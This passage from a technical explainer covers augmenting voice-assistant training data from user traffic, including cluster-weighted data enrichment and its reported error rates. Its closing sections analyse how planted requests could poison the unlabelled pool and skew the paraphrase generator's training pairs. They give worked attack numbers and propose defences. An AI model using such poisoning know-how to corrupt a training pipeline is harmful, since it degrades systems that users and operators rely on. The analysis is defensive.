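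Privacy rules can make the skew worse. Amazon argues that it needs interactions from diverse customers to handle different dialects, accents and vocabulary. Children speak differently from adults, yet the law limits how long a company can keep children's recordings. Anyone who deletes their requests is also missing from the data. An operator could pay people from under-represented groups to record requests, with clear consent.

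New features have few neighbours for a different reason. On the day a device goes on sale, the traffic contains hardly any requests for its functions. The classifier may assign them all the same wrong intent, leaving no disagreement to find. The paraphrase detector has also had no labelled examples of the new intent to learn from.

#### Adding what the training data lack

Le, Garrido Ramas and colleagues, in *De-biasing training data distribution using targeted data enrichment techniques*, address the gap between an assistant's training data and its current traffic. Two of the researchers, Dieu-Thu Le and Kay Rottmann, also worked on SSAT. They convert both sets of utterances into Sentence-BERT vectors, group them into clusters and give each cluster k a weight:

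wₖ = (share of traffic in cluster k) / (share of training data in cluster k)

If requests about a new device make up 3% of traffic but 1% of the training data, their cluster has a weight of 3. The program retrieves unlabelled utterances close to each cluster's average, taking more from clusters with higher weights. A model labels them, and a second model, trained on less data, has to give every predicted intent and slot a probability above 50%.

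The formula fails for a completely new kind of request, because it divides by zero when a cluster contains no training data. An operator could fix this by adding a small number to each count, or by sending such clusters straight to annotators.

The researchers tested the method on commercial assistants in German, with more than a million test utterances, and Portuguese, with more than 500,000. The table shows the relative change in an error rate that covers both intents and slots.

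| Unlabelled traffic added to the training data | German | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Selected with cluster weights, then filtered | −4.59% | −1.74% |
| Selected at random, without cluster weights | +1.26% | +0.46% |
| Added without the final filter | +3.28% | +1.52% |

Adding traffic in its natural proportions made both assistants slightly worse. SSAT's search also uses traffic in its natural proportions, so an operator could use the same weights to choose which utterances to search from.

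Cluster weights bring the training data closer to the traffic, so they don't correct the traffic's skew towards frequent users. If speakers of a dialect send 0.5% of requests, perfect matching gives them 0.5% of the training data. To help them more, an operator has to weight their requests above their share of traffic and measure accuracy for them separately.

The method also initially selected only utterances that the model labelled with high confidence, which probably excludes many unusual phrasings. In another experiment, Le, Garrido Ramas and colleagues added low-confidence utterances that were one edit away from a confidently labelled one. This helped in most subject areas, but errors rose for recipes, one of the smallest. Overall, the change did about as well as using high-confidence utterances, so it is not a dependable fix for rare requests.

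### Requests sent to influence the model

Anyone with an account can add text to an assistant's traffic. Le and colleagues don't discuss deliberate tampering, but researchers have studied it in other systems that learn from unlabelled data. In *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021), Nicholas Carlini found that an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the unlabelled examples could make a classifier misclassify a chosen input. A comparable attack on correctly labelled training data required control of 1%. These systems are vulnerable because they train on their own predicted labels, and existing defences were poorly suited to the problem.

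Those experiments used image classifiers, so the 0.1% figure doesn't carry over directly to text classifiers. In a pool of a million requests, 0.1% would be 1,000 planted requests, which one person could send with a script, while in a pool of 100 million it would be 100,000, which an operator would be more likely to notice.

#### Where SSAT limits the harm

SSAT's variants inherit human labels rather than guessed ones, so an attacker can't teach the classifier a wrong label directly by planting a request. The attack has to work through the generator, T5. If planted pairs teach T5 to change a request's meaning, its variants may inherit labels that no longer fit, and the paraphrase detector is the only automatic check.

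The method of Le, Garrido Ramas and colleagues is more exposed, because it trains on labels predicted by a model. Its second model offers limited protection, since both models are trained on much the same data and may make the same mistake. Consistency training has a similar weakness even though it doesn't use predicted labels as targets, because a planted false pair is used directly to train the classifier.

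Aggregation helps if it counts people, but MARUPA's minimum of ten counts occurrences, so one person could meet it by repeating a request. Requiring ten separate accounts would make an attack harder, but it would also discard most of the rare phrasings that SSAT is meant to find. An operator might therefore have people review rare requests instead of dropping them. Even a count of accounts wouldn't filter out odd requests that thousands of real users make because of a joke spreading online.

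#### Where it makes the problem worse

The nearest-neighbour search does not protect against planted requests, because it selects text that resembles a normal request but gets a different label. An attacker who can test requests on the assistant can write such text. Planted requests may therefore make up a much larger share of the mined pairs than of the traffic. Suppose an attacker plants 1,000 requests among a million, and 500 of them appear in separate pairs that pass the detector. If 5,000 genuine pairs also pass, planted requests are 0.1% of the traffic but appear in 9% of the generator's training pairs.

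Removing exact duplicates won't stop an attacker who varies the wording slightly. Limiting the number of pairs from each account would help more, if the operator applies the limit before anonymising the traffic. People should also read a sample of the pairs that pass, grouped by similarity, because a cluster of near-identical requests from new accounts is easier to spot than a single odd one. Retraining on variants from a tampered generator could still introduce errors that this review misses, so the operator also needs a fixed, human-labelled test set that users can't add to.
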